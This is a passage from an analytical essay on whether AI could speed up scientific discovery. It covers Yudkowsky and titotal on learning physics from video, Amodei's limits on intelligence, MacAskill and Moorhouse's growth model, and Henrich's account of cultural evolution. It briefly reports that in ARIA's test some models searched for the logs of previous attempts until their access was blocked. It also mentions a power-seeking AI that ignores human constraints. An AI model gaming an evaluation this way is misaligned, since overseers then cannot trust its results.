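titotal's main objection is that the video doesn't show masses attracting each other, which is the central idea of even Newton's theory. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly move together. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their gravity would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a light breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the AI would have to suppose that an enormous object lay out of sight below the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed heavy lead balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Nobody gets such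 a measurement by accident. titotal then reveals that the pictures of an apple and some grass in the post are computer graphics, made without any simulation of gravity.

The spaceship is an awkward example for titotal, because Einstein's route to general relativity began with the thought that a person in a closed room couldn't tell gravity from acceleration. A mind that knew enough geometry might well get from there to curved space and time. Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would consider the idea, but titotal takes him to mean that it would think the theory fairly likely, and the criticism succeeds against that stronger claim. An AI that wanted to build something would need to know that the theory was likely, since a correct theory is of little use as one of many candidates. titotal adds that no real AI would have so little information.

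Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with a real AI model and far more data in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained the model on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict the paths of planets accurately, even in solar systems new to it. They then gave it a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it predict the rest. It did badly, and the law of gravity implied by its answers was nonsense. A different sample of solar systems produced a different law.

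In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got much further with the same type of model by building in some simple assumptions. They made it treat nearby positions as similar, and they added noise during training so that small errors would not grow. The model then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler had done. When they also restricted it to the last few positions of each planet, it could no longer fit a curve to the whole orbit and began to represent forces, as Newton had. This supports Yudkowsky's view that how much a learner gets from data depends heavily on the learner. But Liu and colleagues already knew Newton's laws and chose their assumptions accordingly. In the LessWrong discussion *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky called an earlier machine that found physical laws "5% intelligence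 and 95% rigged demo" for the same reason.

Invented laws make a fairer test, because nobody can build in the answer by knowing physics. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), the British research funding agency ARIA describes a test that placed AI models in five simulated worlds, each with about five made-up rules, and gave them up to 24 hours to design and run experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither it nor Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three, and no model found some of the rules, even though ARIA counted only the best of three attempts. Scores had risen sharply in six months. In early runs, some models looked for the logs of previous attempts, and ARIA had to block their access. So the best models of mid-2026 could work out unfamiliar rules from experiments they chose themselves,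 but not reliably, and they were far from the ideal learner.

### Einstein, Mercury and the eclipse

Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity as their main historical example. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, and Newton's theory left about 43 arcseconds of that turning per century unexplained, roughly a hundredth of a degree. General relativity, which Einstein completed in November 1915, accounted for the difference. In May 1919, expeditions under Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington photographed stars near the eclipsed sun and confirmed another prediction, that the sun's gravity bends starlight. Yudkowsky and Soares think the case for the theory was already clear from Mercury's orbit. Scientists gave this evidence less weight because the measurements were older than the theory, and they regard this habit as a crutch for people prone to hindsight and cheating.

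They are largely right about Mercury. Someone can adjust a flexible theory to match almost any known number, but general relativity had nothing to adjust. The students in *That Alien Message* also show how old data can test a theory as a new experiment would, if the people who invent the theory haven't seen all the data.

The eclipse test supports Yudkowsky and Soares less clearly. They say it took eight years, which is correct only if one counts from 1911, when Einstein published an early prediction of how far starlight would bend. That prediction was half the correct value. German astronomers travelled to the Crimea to check it during the 1914 eclipse, but war broke out and they got no result. If they had succeeded, they would have found Einstein wrong. He corrected the figure in 1915 without any help from an eclipse, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view, but careful reasoning had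 left one of the best minds in history with the wrong figure for four years.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, also treats general relativity as a discovery made from scarce data, but is less optimistic about AI. Zahavy argues that today's generative AI is good at finding patterns and is rapidly mastering proof, but lacks a way to leap to a new explanation. The data were scarce only in the sense that there were few observations Newton's theory couldn't explain. As titotal points out, those observations rested on centuries of precise measurements with telescopes. Einstein also started from a theory of light and electricity that summed up decades of laboratory work. An AI would benefit from all of this work and another century of it, but people had to collect the data first.

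Old data can also support the wrong theory. Le Verrier had found Neptune by trusting Newton's theory and proposing an unseen planet, so he tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way. Astronomers spent decades looking close to the sun for a planet that wasn't there. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes a similar choice after the Michelson–Morley experiment failed to detect the ether, the substance supposed to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that moving objects shrink in the direction of travel, just enough to make it undetectable. Einstein's special relativity fitted the same result without an ether. A good reasoner might have preferred Einstein's theory because it was simpler, but Le Verrier couldn't have relied on simplicity to decide when to propose a new planet and when to give up Newton's theory.

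### The Human Genome Project

The other historical example concerns faster tools. Yudkowsky and Soares say that planners expected the Human Genome Project, which set out to read the three billion letters of human DNA, to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and they say researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. The overall time saved was modest, but the late speedup is more impressive, because anyone judging halfway through by the amount of DNA read so far would have expected the project to take far longer than it did.

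A rival company, Celera, went further in replacing laboratory work with computation. It broke the whole genome into random fragments, read them, and used computers and some of the public project's data to work out how they fitted together. This avoided much of the slow work of mapping the fragments first.

Reading DNA is unusually easy to speed up, however. DNA doesn't have to grow or age before a machine can read it, so the project mainly needed throughput, which more and better machines could supply. Still, about 8% of the genome remained unread until 2022. Much of it was so repetitive that the machines of 2003, which read DNA in short pieces, could not show where each piece belonged.

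The genome also shows why knowing the laws of physics wouldn't be enough. A brilliant mind might guess those laws from a few clues because they are short, but no theory predicts the order of the letters in human DNA, which is the result of billions of years of accidents. Each letter is one of four and so carries up to two bits, for a total of about six billion bits in the whole genome. Someone who knew only the laws of physics could not get that much information from a few frames of video, however well they reasoned. Much the same is true of which molecules a cell contains and what each of them does. An AI with a perfect theory of atoms could in principle simulate a cell, but only after finding out what the cell contained.

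Gathering evidence need not be slow. A modern machine can read a person's genome in about a day. Learning how a gene affects someone by the age of eighty takes longer, but researchers can study people who are already eighty, many of whom have medical records, instead of waiting for younger people to age.

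## The middle view: large gains, with limits that differ by field

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei argues roughly that slow experiments could hold an advanced AI back a great deal and still leave it able to transform medicine within ten years. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, so he has a commercial interest in high hopes for AI. But he previously worked in biology and neuroscience, and has spent time trying to get clean measurements from cells.

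Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The model has no body, but it can run laboratory equipment through a computer or tell people which experiments to do. Amodei doesn't believe this country could remake the world in days, because it would still have to build hardware and wait for cells to grow. He finds it equally implausible that the country would add very little, a concern he has heard from the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias.

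### Five limits on intelligence

An air force with no spare planes gains little by hiring more pilots, so economists would say that the marginal returns to pilots are low. Amodei proposes asking how high the *marginal returns to intelligence* are, meaning how much extra progress extra intelligence brings when everything else stays fixed. He guesses that five things limit those returns.

| Limit | Amodei's example | What might loosen it |
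|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and a cancer cure may take many experiments in sequence | Tests in a dish that replace tests on live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them | A bigger accelerator, built sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict far ahead how three bodies will move under one another's gravity | Very little, if the system is chaotic |
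| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials must follow the law, and rules or misplaced fears held back nuclear power and supersonic flight | Better-run trials, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy | Nothing |

Chaos severely limits how far ahead a system can be predicted. If the error in a forecast grows tenfold every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately adds only three days of useful forecast, however intelligent the forecaster is.

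Amodei agrees with the sceptics that slow tests and missing data limit progress, and like Kevin Kelly, he gives the example of particle physicists who lack data. But he expects the limits, apart from the laws of physics, to be strictest at first and then loosen. For example, an AI that can't speed up experiments on mice might, after a few years, develop a test that doesn't need them.

Like the caution that slowed self-driving cars, the human constraints restrain only an AI that respects them. Amodei assumes that the AI will respect them, so his timetable doesn't automatically apply to an AI that wants power and doesn't care how it gets it.

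### Ten times faster in biology

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the field's progress. Most of them are tools for measuring living things or altering them precisely, such as gene editing, DNA sequencing and better microscopes. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

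One of Amodei's reasons is that a tiny number of scientists make most of these discoveries, often the same people more than once. If success depended mainly on who happened to run the right long experiment, the discoveries would be spread across more scientists. This is suggestive, but a scientist with one famous result also finds it easier to get money, staff and equipment for the next. Amodei's partial answer is that many of the successful projects were small and had little support.

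Amodei also thinks people could have made many of the discoveries years earlier. His main example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system. He says biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

The history is less favourable to him than that. Japanese researchers noticed odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987, but biologists did not connect them to immunity until the mid-2000s, when database searches showed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. Those searches could not have worked until the databases contained enough virus DNA. Experiments on yoghurt bacteria confirmed the link to immunity in 2007, and the editing tool followed in 2012. A cleverer scientist might have saved some of the 25 years, but the necessary data were missing for much of that time.

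AI systems can now do the database search quickly. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that Anthropic used about 950 AI agents to search a huge collection of DNA data. The company says the agents found a system resembling CRISPR. Anthropic's experts don't know what the system does, and finding out will take laboratory work, as it did with CRISPR.

*AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* (Plesa, 2026) supports Amodei's emphasis on tools. Plesa argues that biologists can have any two of speed, breadth and a living cell, but not all three. A white blood cell hunting bacteria keeps sensing where they are and correcting its course, but the best way to study its internal state is to kill it and measure 20,000 things once. On Plesa's account, much more data of the present kind would not help much, but a new instrument might help enormously. An AI would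 have to invent the instrument and then have somebody build, test and fix it.

Amodei's last reason is that many of the big discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so different teams can pursue them at the same time. If each took three years of experiments that nobody could shorten, a thousand teams working in parallel would produce nothing for three years and then a thousand discoveries at once. The wait would delay the discoveries without reducing their number.

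He concludes that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical of 100 years in a single year, since that would require animal experiments and new laboratory equipment to work the first time. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as fast on average. The two opinions are consistent if the main obstacle is a fixed delay at the start. They also show how wide his range is. The tenfold figure comes from his judgement as a biologist rather than a calculation.

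Amodei thinks clinical trials need not rule out this timetable, because much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. A trial of a drug with three times the effect needs only about a ninth as many patients. He points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he allows about a year per drug from start to finish, with a few tries each. But a slow disease takes just as long to develop in a smaller trial. Amodei thinks AI might double the human lifespan within his 5-to-10-year timetable, but he admits in a footnote that nobody might know by then whether it had.

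### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use an economic model where Amodei relies on experience. They ask how much more research effort it would take to fit a hundred years of technological progress, at the recent pace, into ten. Their model is

$$\text{rate of progress} = \alpha \times S^{0.75} \times A^{-2.4}$$

where *S* is the amount of research effort, *A* is the level of technology already reached and α is a constant. The power of 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, so that a hundred times the effort gives only about thirty times the speed. The negative power of *A* reflects the fact that people find the easy ideas first. With effort unchanged, doubling the level of technology would cut the rate of progress to about a fifth.

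The estimate then goes as follows:

1. To make progress ten times faster overnight, research effort must jump to about 21.5 times its present level, because 21.5 to the power of 0.75 is 10.
2. Good ideas then become scarce ten times as quickly as they do now. To keep up, effort must grow by 40% a year instead of today's 4%, which multiplies it by about 29 over the decade.
3. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives roughly 620. An overnight jump is unrealistic, though, and if effort grows smoothly instead it has to double every year. Ten doublings make about 1,000.
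4. Thinking is only part of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse add a further factor of ten for experiments and equipment, which brings the total to 10,000.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to supply far more research effort than this. Their conservative scenario starts when AI systems together do as much research as humans, and assumes that developers can no longer make training runs any bigger. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, through better algorithms and more computers to run the models on. After ten years it has grown about ten million times. (The paper later says ten billion, but growing fivefold a year for ten years comes to just under ten million.) Even the ten-million figure is a thousand times more than the estimate requires, so they consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

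Most of the inputs are guesses or rough averages. The two powers come from studies of the whole economy between 1930 and 2015, when human research effort grew by about 4% a year. Nobody knows whether the same powers would hold if research effort doubled every year. The growth rates for AI are extrapolations. MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that research effort rises in line with the number of AI researchers, and they simply choose the extra factor of ten.

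That last choice is at least consistent with a model in one of their footnotes, where thinking counts for 70% of research and physical work and equipment for the other 30%. They take the split from the share of research spending that goes on labour. If the amount of equipment stays fixed, the model implies that thinking must increase about 7,400-fold, fairly close to their 10,000. But the model also lets extra thinking make up for missing equipment without limit, so a baker with one oven could match any number of bakeries by planning hard enough.

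In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a case that favours the sceptics much more. They suppose that AI researchers first do all the work that can go on in parallel, leaving mainly experiments that must wait for one another. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds a fixed amount to the speed of progress instead of multiplying it. Ten million times the effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even if good ideas never become harder to find. The overnight jump to ten times the speed would take about 160,000 times the effort, compared with 21.5 times in the main model. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that in this version their case "no longer seems clear". Their forecast therefore depends heavily on how much research has to happen in series, and they have no measurement of that.

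The century of progress is also an average over all fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse say the world could reach it with no advance in medicine or particle physics, if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough. Someone could accept their whole argument and still expect new drugs to arrive slowly. The prospects of an AI seeking power would depend heavily on which fields moved fast.

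### What becomes scarce when reasoning is cheap

AI agents searching for a material that can survive extreme conditions might propose 10,000 recipes and use simulations to cut the list to 40. The laboratory can make only six of them, and the testing instrument's schedule has room for only two. If the agents proposed a million recipes instead, the laboratory would still test two, though those two might be better.

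*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), an October paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, assumes that AI does nearly all computer-based scientific work better, faster and more cheaply than people, and examines what would then hold science back. DeBardeleben describes a "scarcity inversion" in which ideas, software and analysis become plentiful, as they are already becoming in mathematics. Four things stay scarce: physical access (time on instruments and materials to test), selection (deciding what deserves a test), validation (establishing what the results support), and institutions that can take responsibility for a decision.

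Choosing which experiments to run is harder than ranking proposals from best to worst. The top 40 recipes might all rest on the same wrong assumption about how the material fails, and an efficient laboratory would then spend its whole budget testing recipes that share this flaw. DeBardeleben suggests reserving some instrument time for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the others. Using several AI models may help, but models that learned from the same data can share the same error. Similarly, agreement between models can't replace a measurement when validating a result, and a measurement may take weeks even when the analysis takes seconds.

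DeBardeleben raises the obvious objection that choosing experiments and checking conclusions are mostly reasoning, so if reasoning becomes easy, they should become easy too. DeBardeleben replies that a limit remains wherever a task needs something reasoning can't provide, such as a measurement nobody has made or the authority to accept a risk.

That reply is convincing about measurements, but it makes selection and validation look less like separate shortages. Both come mostly from limited physical access. A laboratory has to choose carefully between recipes because it can test so few, and it struggles to confirm a result because that takes more tests. Much of the shortage of access is a shortage of throughput, since a second instrument would let the laboratory test four recipes instead of two.

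DeBardeleben's fourth scarcity would slow a careful laboratory more than a reckless one. The paper also concludes that national laboratories will become more valuable. DeBardeleben works at one, so this conclusion is perhaps unsurprising, but the argument about instruments doesn't depend on who makes it.

Some evidence also suggests that reasoning can stall before any experiment is run. DeBardeleben describes a study by Pal and colleagues of an AI system that built a network of scientific concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, it was still adding concepts and finding new links between them, but it had stopped moving further from where it began. At that point a new experiment might have been more useful than another round of reasoning, though a better system might have gone further.

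### Why would AI stop at genius?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting online on Amodei's essay, objected that it seems to hold AI at an arbitrary level for 5 to 10 years, with perhaps a million AIs that are a bit smarter than the smartest humans and up to a hundred times faster. He saw no argument for why they wouldn't become far smarter, faster and more numerous in that time. If AI beat the top human experts in 2027, he expected that a determined effort could multiply the world's energy production more than ten billion times by 2035. That is about a million times all the sunlight reaching the Earth, so nearly all of it would have to come from space. With that much energy and better computers, people could use brute-force computation to solve many problems that now need experiments.

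Other commenters questioned the limits themselves. One asked how anybody could be confident that most of them couldn't be sped up or avoided, when AI might put more thought into a single problem than civilization has ever put into anything. Another used Amodei's own argument against him. If a few new tools account for most progress in biology because they get around its difficulties, similar tools might do the same in other fields. Molecule-sized machines could run experiments very quickly, and even human-like robots might speed up physical work at least tenfold.

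Amodei had anticipated part of this in a footnote to the essay. He thinks AI probably will help to build more powerful AI, but that the effect on science will be smaller than people imagine, because the marginal returns to intelligence fall. AI would keep getting smarter quickly, but other factors would increasingly determine the pace of progress. He has since become more definite about AI's role in building more powerful AI. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, in a passage Lockwood quotes, he says AI may be only one or two years from building its successor by itself.

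He hasn't changed his mind about the second half. In February 2026 he told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that in some areas of biology "you just have to interact with the world", try things, and either comply with the laws on new medicines or change them. He doubted that a "Machine God" would do much better at such problems than 100 million geniuses. In chess and Go, by contrast, he thinks more intelligence can keep helping a player far beyond the human level.

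The footnote shows that Amodei did consider self-improving AI, but it doesn't show that the returns fall as fast as he believes. That is hard to show within his own framework, because he expects intelligence to find ways around most of the limits eventually, and a greater intelligence would presumably find them sooner. His critics have no measurements either. They are right that nobody has proved the limits firm, but listing many conceivable shortcuts doesn't establish how soon any of them would work. Opinions vary even within Anthropic, where one employee who joined the discussion saw a 30–40% chance of molecule-sized machines, vast solar collectors around the sun and the like within Amodei's 5 to 10 years.

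Part of the disagreement is about what people will allow. Amodei thinks there is a maximum speed at which AI could improve human society humanely. But he also told Douthat that an AI with no need to care about humans might go to Mars, build automated factories and start its own society, and he did not claim that the same maximum would apply there.

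## What held early humans back

Sceptics who argue from history assume that people stayed weak for so long because testing ideas against the world was slow. There are at least four other explanations. Early humans may have forgotten too much of what they found out, or lived in groups too small and scattered to build on it. The Ice Age climate may have made farming impossible, or the brain may have changed late, in ways that are barely visible in skulls. These explanations can all be partly true, but they have very different implications for AI.

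| Explanation | What early humans lacked | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slow feedback | Quick, clear results from what they tried | A cap on speed, because an AI must wait for some of the same results |
| Poor retention | A reliable way to keep and copy discoveries | Little delay, because copies of an AI can share an exact memory |
| Few, scattered people | Enough minds in touch with one another | Little delay, if many copies pool what they learn |
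| Unstable climate | Weather steady enough for crops | Almost nothing |
| Late genetic change | A fully modern brain | Power may come fairly soon after minds improve |

### Techniques that nobody understood

Bitter manioc is a nourishing root that releases cyanide. In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon make it safe. They scrape, grate and wash the root, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, so a cook who skipped the other steps would save a lot of work and notice nothing wrong, because the damage from small doses of cyanide builds up over years. Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa without the full recipe, and centuries later badly prepared manioc still poisons people there.

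The cooks don't know why the steps work, and probably nobody ever worked out the whole recipe. Henrich theorizes that people copy whoever seems most successful, including steps that look pointless, and that lucky mistakes and occasional experiments survive because others copy them. The result is *cumulative culture*, a stock of techniques that people improve and pass on until it exceeds what any one person could invent. Many animals have culture in the weaker sense of habits learned from one another, as *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) points out.

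Manioc is a good example of slow feedback. A family with no knowledge of chemistry might need decades to notice that a shorter recipe was harming them, and even then could blame something else. A chemist can measure the cyanide in a sample the same day, so an AI that started with today's chemistry would not face that wait.

In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested whether a technique can improve without anyone understanding it. Students in Lille tried to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set at any of 12 positions. Weights near the hub make the wheel easier to spin, and an off-centre arrangement can give it a faster start. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and all but the first in each chain saw the settings and speeds from the previous student's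 last two attempts. Afterwards the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

The average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first person in a chain to 146 for the fifth, out of a possible maximum of about 154. Understanding did not rise, with an average score of 4.6 out of 10 for the first person and 4.5 for the fifth.

In another 14 chains, the students could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate, mainly because most of the theories were wrong or incomplete. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both effects. Those whose theory correctly described only one effect tended to try only settings that fitted it, and so learned less about the other.

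This gives the sceptics some support, since the students improved their wheels by trying things out rather than by understanding them. However, each run took less than half a minute, and a chain needed only 25 runs to get within about 5% of the maximum. With 20,736 possible settings, the students must have been choosing fairly sensibly. Olivier Morin of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History made a similar point in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, noting that the students avoided settings that were bad in every respect. Someone who knew enough mechanics could have calculated a good setting before the first run, and the sceptics' opponents expect a better mind to do the same.

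Later versions of the experiment have not settled how to interpret its results. A team in Lyon concluded that people's own technical reasoning mattered as well as copying. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people and got much the same results as in Lille. But in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, they argue that the experiment records only what people do, so it can't show how they were thinking.

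*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that copying a technique without understanding it works only as long as conditions stay the same. If the usual materials run out, someone who knows why the technique works can adapt it, but someone who knows only the steps may have to start again. Early humans may therefore have needed many more trials than a learner with good theories would.

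### Tasmania and the loss of skills

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when a land bridge joined it to Australia. Rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) argues that the Tasmanians then gradually lost their most difficult skills because each generation had too few people to learn from.

When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared soon afterwards. Henrich thinks the Tasmanians probably also lost warm clothing and fishing, though another researcher has suggested that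 the early fish bones taken as evidence of fishing came from the stomachs of seals.

To explain how this could happen, Henrich built a mathematical model. Everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most fall short, but a few do better than their teacher through luck or experiment. The average skill then changes in each generation by

$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

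where α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β is how much the copies vary, and *N* is the number of people learning the skill. The first term always pulls skill down. The second pushes it up, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who does exceptionally well and whom the next generation can copy.

Suppose a skill is hard to copy, with α at 8 and β at 1. The average skill then rises by 0.87 each generation with 4,000 learners but falls by 0.52 with 1,000, and the break-even point is about 1,670. For an easier skill, with α at 6, about 230 learners are enough. A group that shrank to 1,000 would therefore keep improving its simple tools while losing its complex ones. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had roughly 800 to 1,000 people learning any given skill, and notes that its stone tools did get somewhat better.

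The model also suggests what would happen if the learners were copies of an AI. If copying were perfect, α would be zero, so no skill would ever decline, however small the group. But β would also be zero, so no skill would improve unless the copies deliberately tried different things. Even then, adding copies would have a limited effect, because improvement depends on the logarithm of *N*. With no copying losses, going from a thousand copies to a million would not quite double the improvement in each generation. An AI would gain far more from having shorter generations, perhaps minutes instead of decades.

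How short they could be depends partly on how quickly people can tell who is most skilled. Henrich leaves this out of the model by assuming that everyone can tell. Watching people shoot arrows for an afternoon would be enough to find the best archer, but finding the cook whose manioc is safest could take a lifetime.

Henrich rejects the simpler explanation that Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed in a cold, wet climate. He compares them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived in a similar climate even further from the equator. The Fuegians had bows, fishing nets, several kinds of barbed spear and sewn clothing. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they were in contact with larger groups to the north.

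Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject Henrich's account. They say that bone points are the only objects the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which were harder to make. This is a serious problem for a model in which the hardest skills disappear first. Forgetting is also an unlikely explanation, since anyone who wanted bone points could presumably have reinvented them in an afternoon.

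Vaesen and colleagues also object that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the best expert around. Henrich had considered a mixture of the two and found it slowed change without altering the break-even point. But his equation for the mixture assumes that learning from parents causes no loss on average, which seems generous. When Vaesen and colleagues simulated people who learned only from their parents, population size made no difference to skill.

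### Small and scattered groups

*Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) distinguishes two disadvantages of small populations. A small population has fewer inventors, and it is more likely to lose an invention by chance, for instance when the only two people who know how to build a canoe drown.

In *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009) extended Henrich's model from one group to many. They simulated 100 groups over 100 generations. Children learned first from a parent and then perhaps from someone more skilled, and some people moved between groups. When one half of the simulated world had ten times as many groups per square kilometre as the other, it accumulated more skill, even though people could cross the boundary. More movement between groups had the same effect as larger groups.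 Once there were more than about 50 groups, adding more made little difference, and skill depended instead on how much contact the groups had.

The team then compared the model with real dates. They used genetic data to estimate how densely people lived in Europe 45,000 years ago, when art and complex tools became common. Sub-Saharan Africa would have reached the same density about 101,000 years ago, not long before beads, engravings and barbed bone points began to appear there. The Middle East and North Africa would have reached it an estimated 40,000 years ago, which also fits reasonably well.

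The method did badly elsewhere, predicting the change about 22,000 years too early in southern Asia and about 18,000 years too early in northern and central Asia. The genetic data also showed no fall in population to explain why many of the African innovations disappeared for tens of thousands of years. Powell and his co-authors acknowledge these failures and suggest that their data may have missed population crashes. Even the European starting point, an estimate of about 2,900 breeding individuals, is uncertain, with a plausible range from under 300 to nearly 16,000. According to Vaesen and colleagues, newer genetic estimates suggest that Africa's population was shrinking when the innovations appeared there, and that Europe's was at a historic low.

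Evidence from present-day and recent societies is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. But Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that also considered other possible causes, such as how often food ran short. Only two found an effect of population, and both studied people who produced their own food. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of going hungry predicts the complexity of tools better than population density does. Everyone was a hunter-gatherer for most of the long delay, so the evidence for an effect of population is weakest for the period that matters most to the argument.

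Laboratory results support the idea more. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (2024) reviews experiments in which people improved paper airplanes, baskets and solutions to puzzles. Techniques were more likely to accumulate when people could teach or talk to one another, and when groups were larger or partly connected. Groups that don't share everything at once may explore a wider range of ideas, so a million AI copies that immediately adopted the same best answer might do worse than a thousand teams that shared results once a week.

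Larger populations and more contact between groups probably helped, but nobody has shown that a shortage of people was the main cause of the delay. Even if it was, that would still leave the question of why there were so few people.

### A climate unfit for farming

Human populations can grow quickly. *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2001) calculates that a population at 1% of what its land can feed, growing by at most 1% a year, would reach 99% in about 920 years. At that rate, 10,000 people could have filled the Old World in about 1,400 years. Early humans were therefore rare because the land could feed only so many hunter-gatherers, not because they lacked time to multiply. To feed more people, they would have had to get food in a new way.

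Richerson and his co-authors argue that the climate of the last Ice Age ruled out farming, the most important new way of getting food. Greenland ice records past temperatures, in some places almost decade by decade. It shows that the Ice Age climate swung sharply, sometimes within a few decades, while the past 11,600 years have been much steadier. Off California, the sea temperature varied by about 8 degrees Celsius during the Ice Age and has varied by about 2 since. Droughts and floods that now come once a century might then have come once a decade. The air also held less carbon dioxide, at 190 parts per million compared with 250 when the steady period began, so plants grew less well.

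The timing fits the climate explanation well. People took up farming independently in seven well-studied parts of the world, and perhaps in two or three others, all after the climate became stable. If they had only needed time to learn about plants, it would be a strange coincidence for so many separate groups to learn enough within the same few thousand years, after 200,000 years or more without farming.

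On this account, most of the long delay is not evidence about AI. A would-be farmer who lost every crop was held back by the weather, not by a lack of intelligence or by slow experiments, and data centres don't depend on a good harvest.

But climate can't be the whole explanation. Some records suggest that the climate was also steady between about 127,000 and 117,000 years ago, and nobody farmed then. Richerson and colleagues reply that people at that time probably lacked the mental or cultural abilities for farming, but that reply relies on one of the other explanations. Even during the recent steady period, nobody farmed in California or Australia until Europeans arrived. The Jomon people of Japan lived in settled villages with plenty of pottery 11,000 years ago, yet serious farming reached Japan only about 2,500 years ago, with rice from the mainland.

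The climate explanation also depends on farming being slow to develop. Otherwise people could have taken it up whenever the weather was good for a century or two. In the Near East, one of the fastest cases, the change from ordinary hunting and gathering to farming villages took about 4,000 years, or about 4,000 harvests. Modern breeders usually need only about ten years to produce a new variety of wheat, though they start with wheat that is already domesticated.

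The growing season therefore accounts for only a small part of those 4,000 years. Richerson and his co-authors list other things that can hold a society back. People who eat mostly plants have to discover which combinations make a healthy diet and how to cook them. They also have to change their customs about who does which work and who owns the land, and such customs change slowly.

### A late change in the brain

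As with the rounding of the skull, a late genetic change would shorten the delay and support those who expect a more intelligent AI to become powerful quickly. Richard Klein thinks a lucky mutation changed the brain about 50,000 years ago, and that the art, ornaments and better tools that followed together made people much better at surviving and reproducing. In a passage quoted by Stone Pages, he sees this as a sign of "true evolutionary change as opposed to mere historical change". The mutation would have changed how the brain worked without necessarily changing its size, so the idea is hard to refute with fossils.

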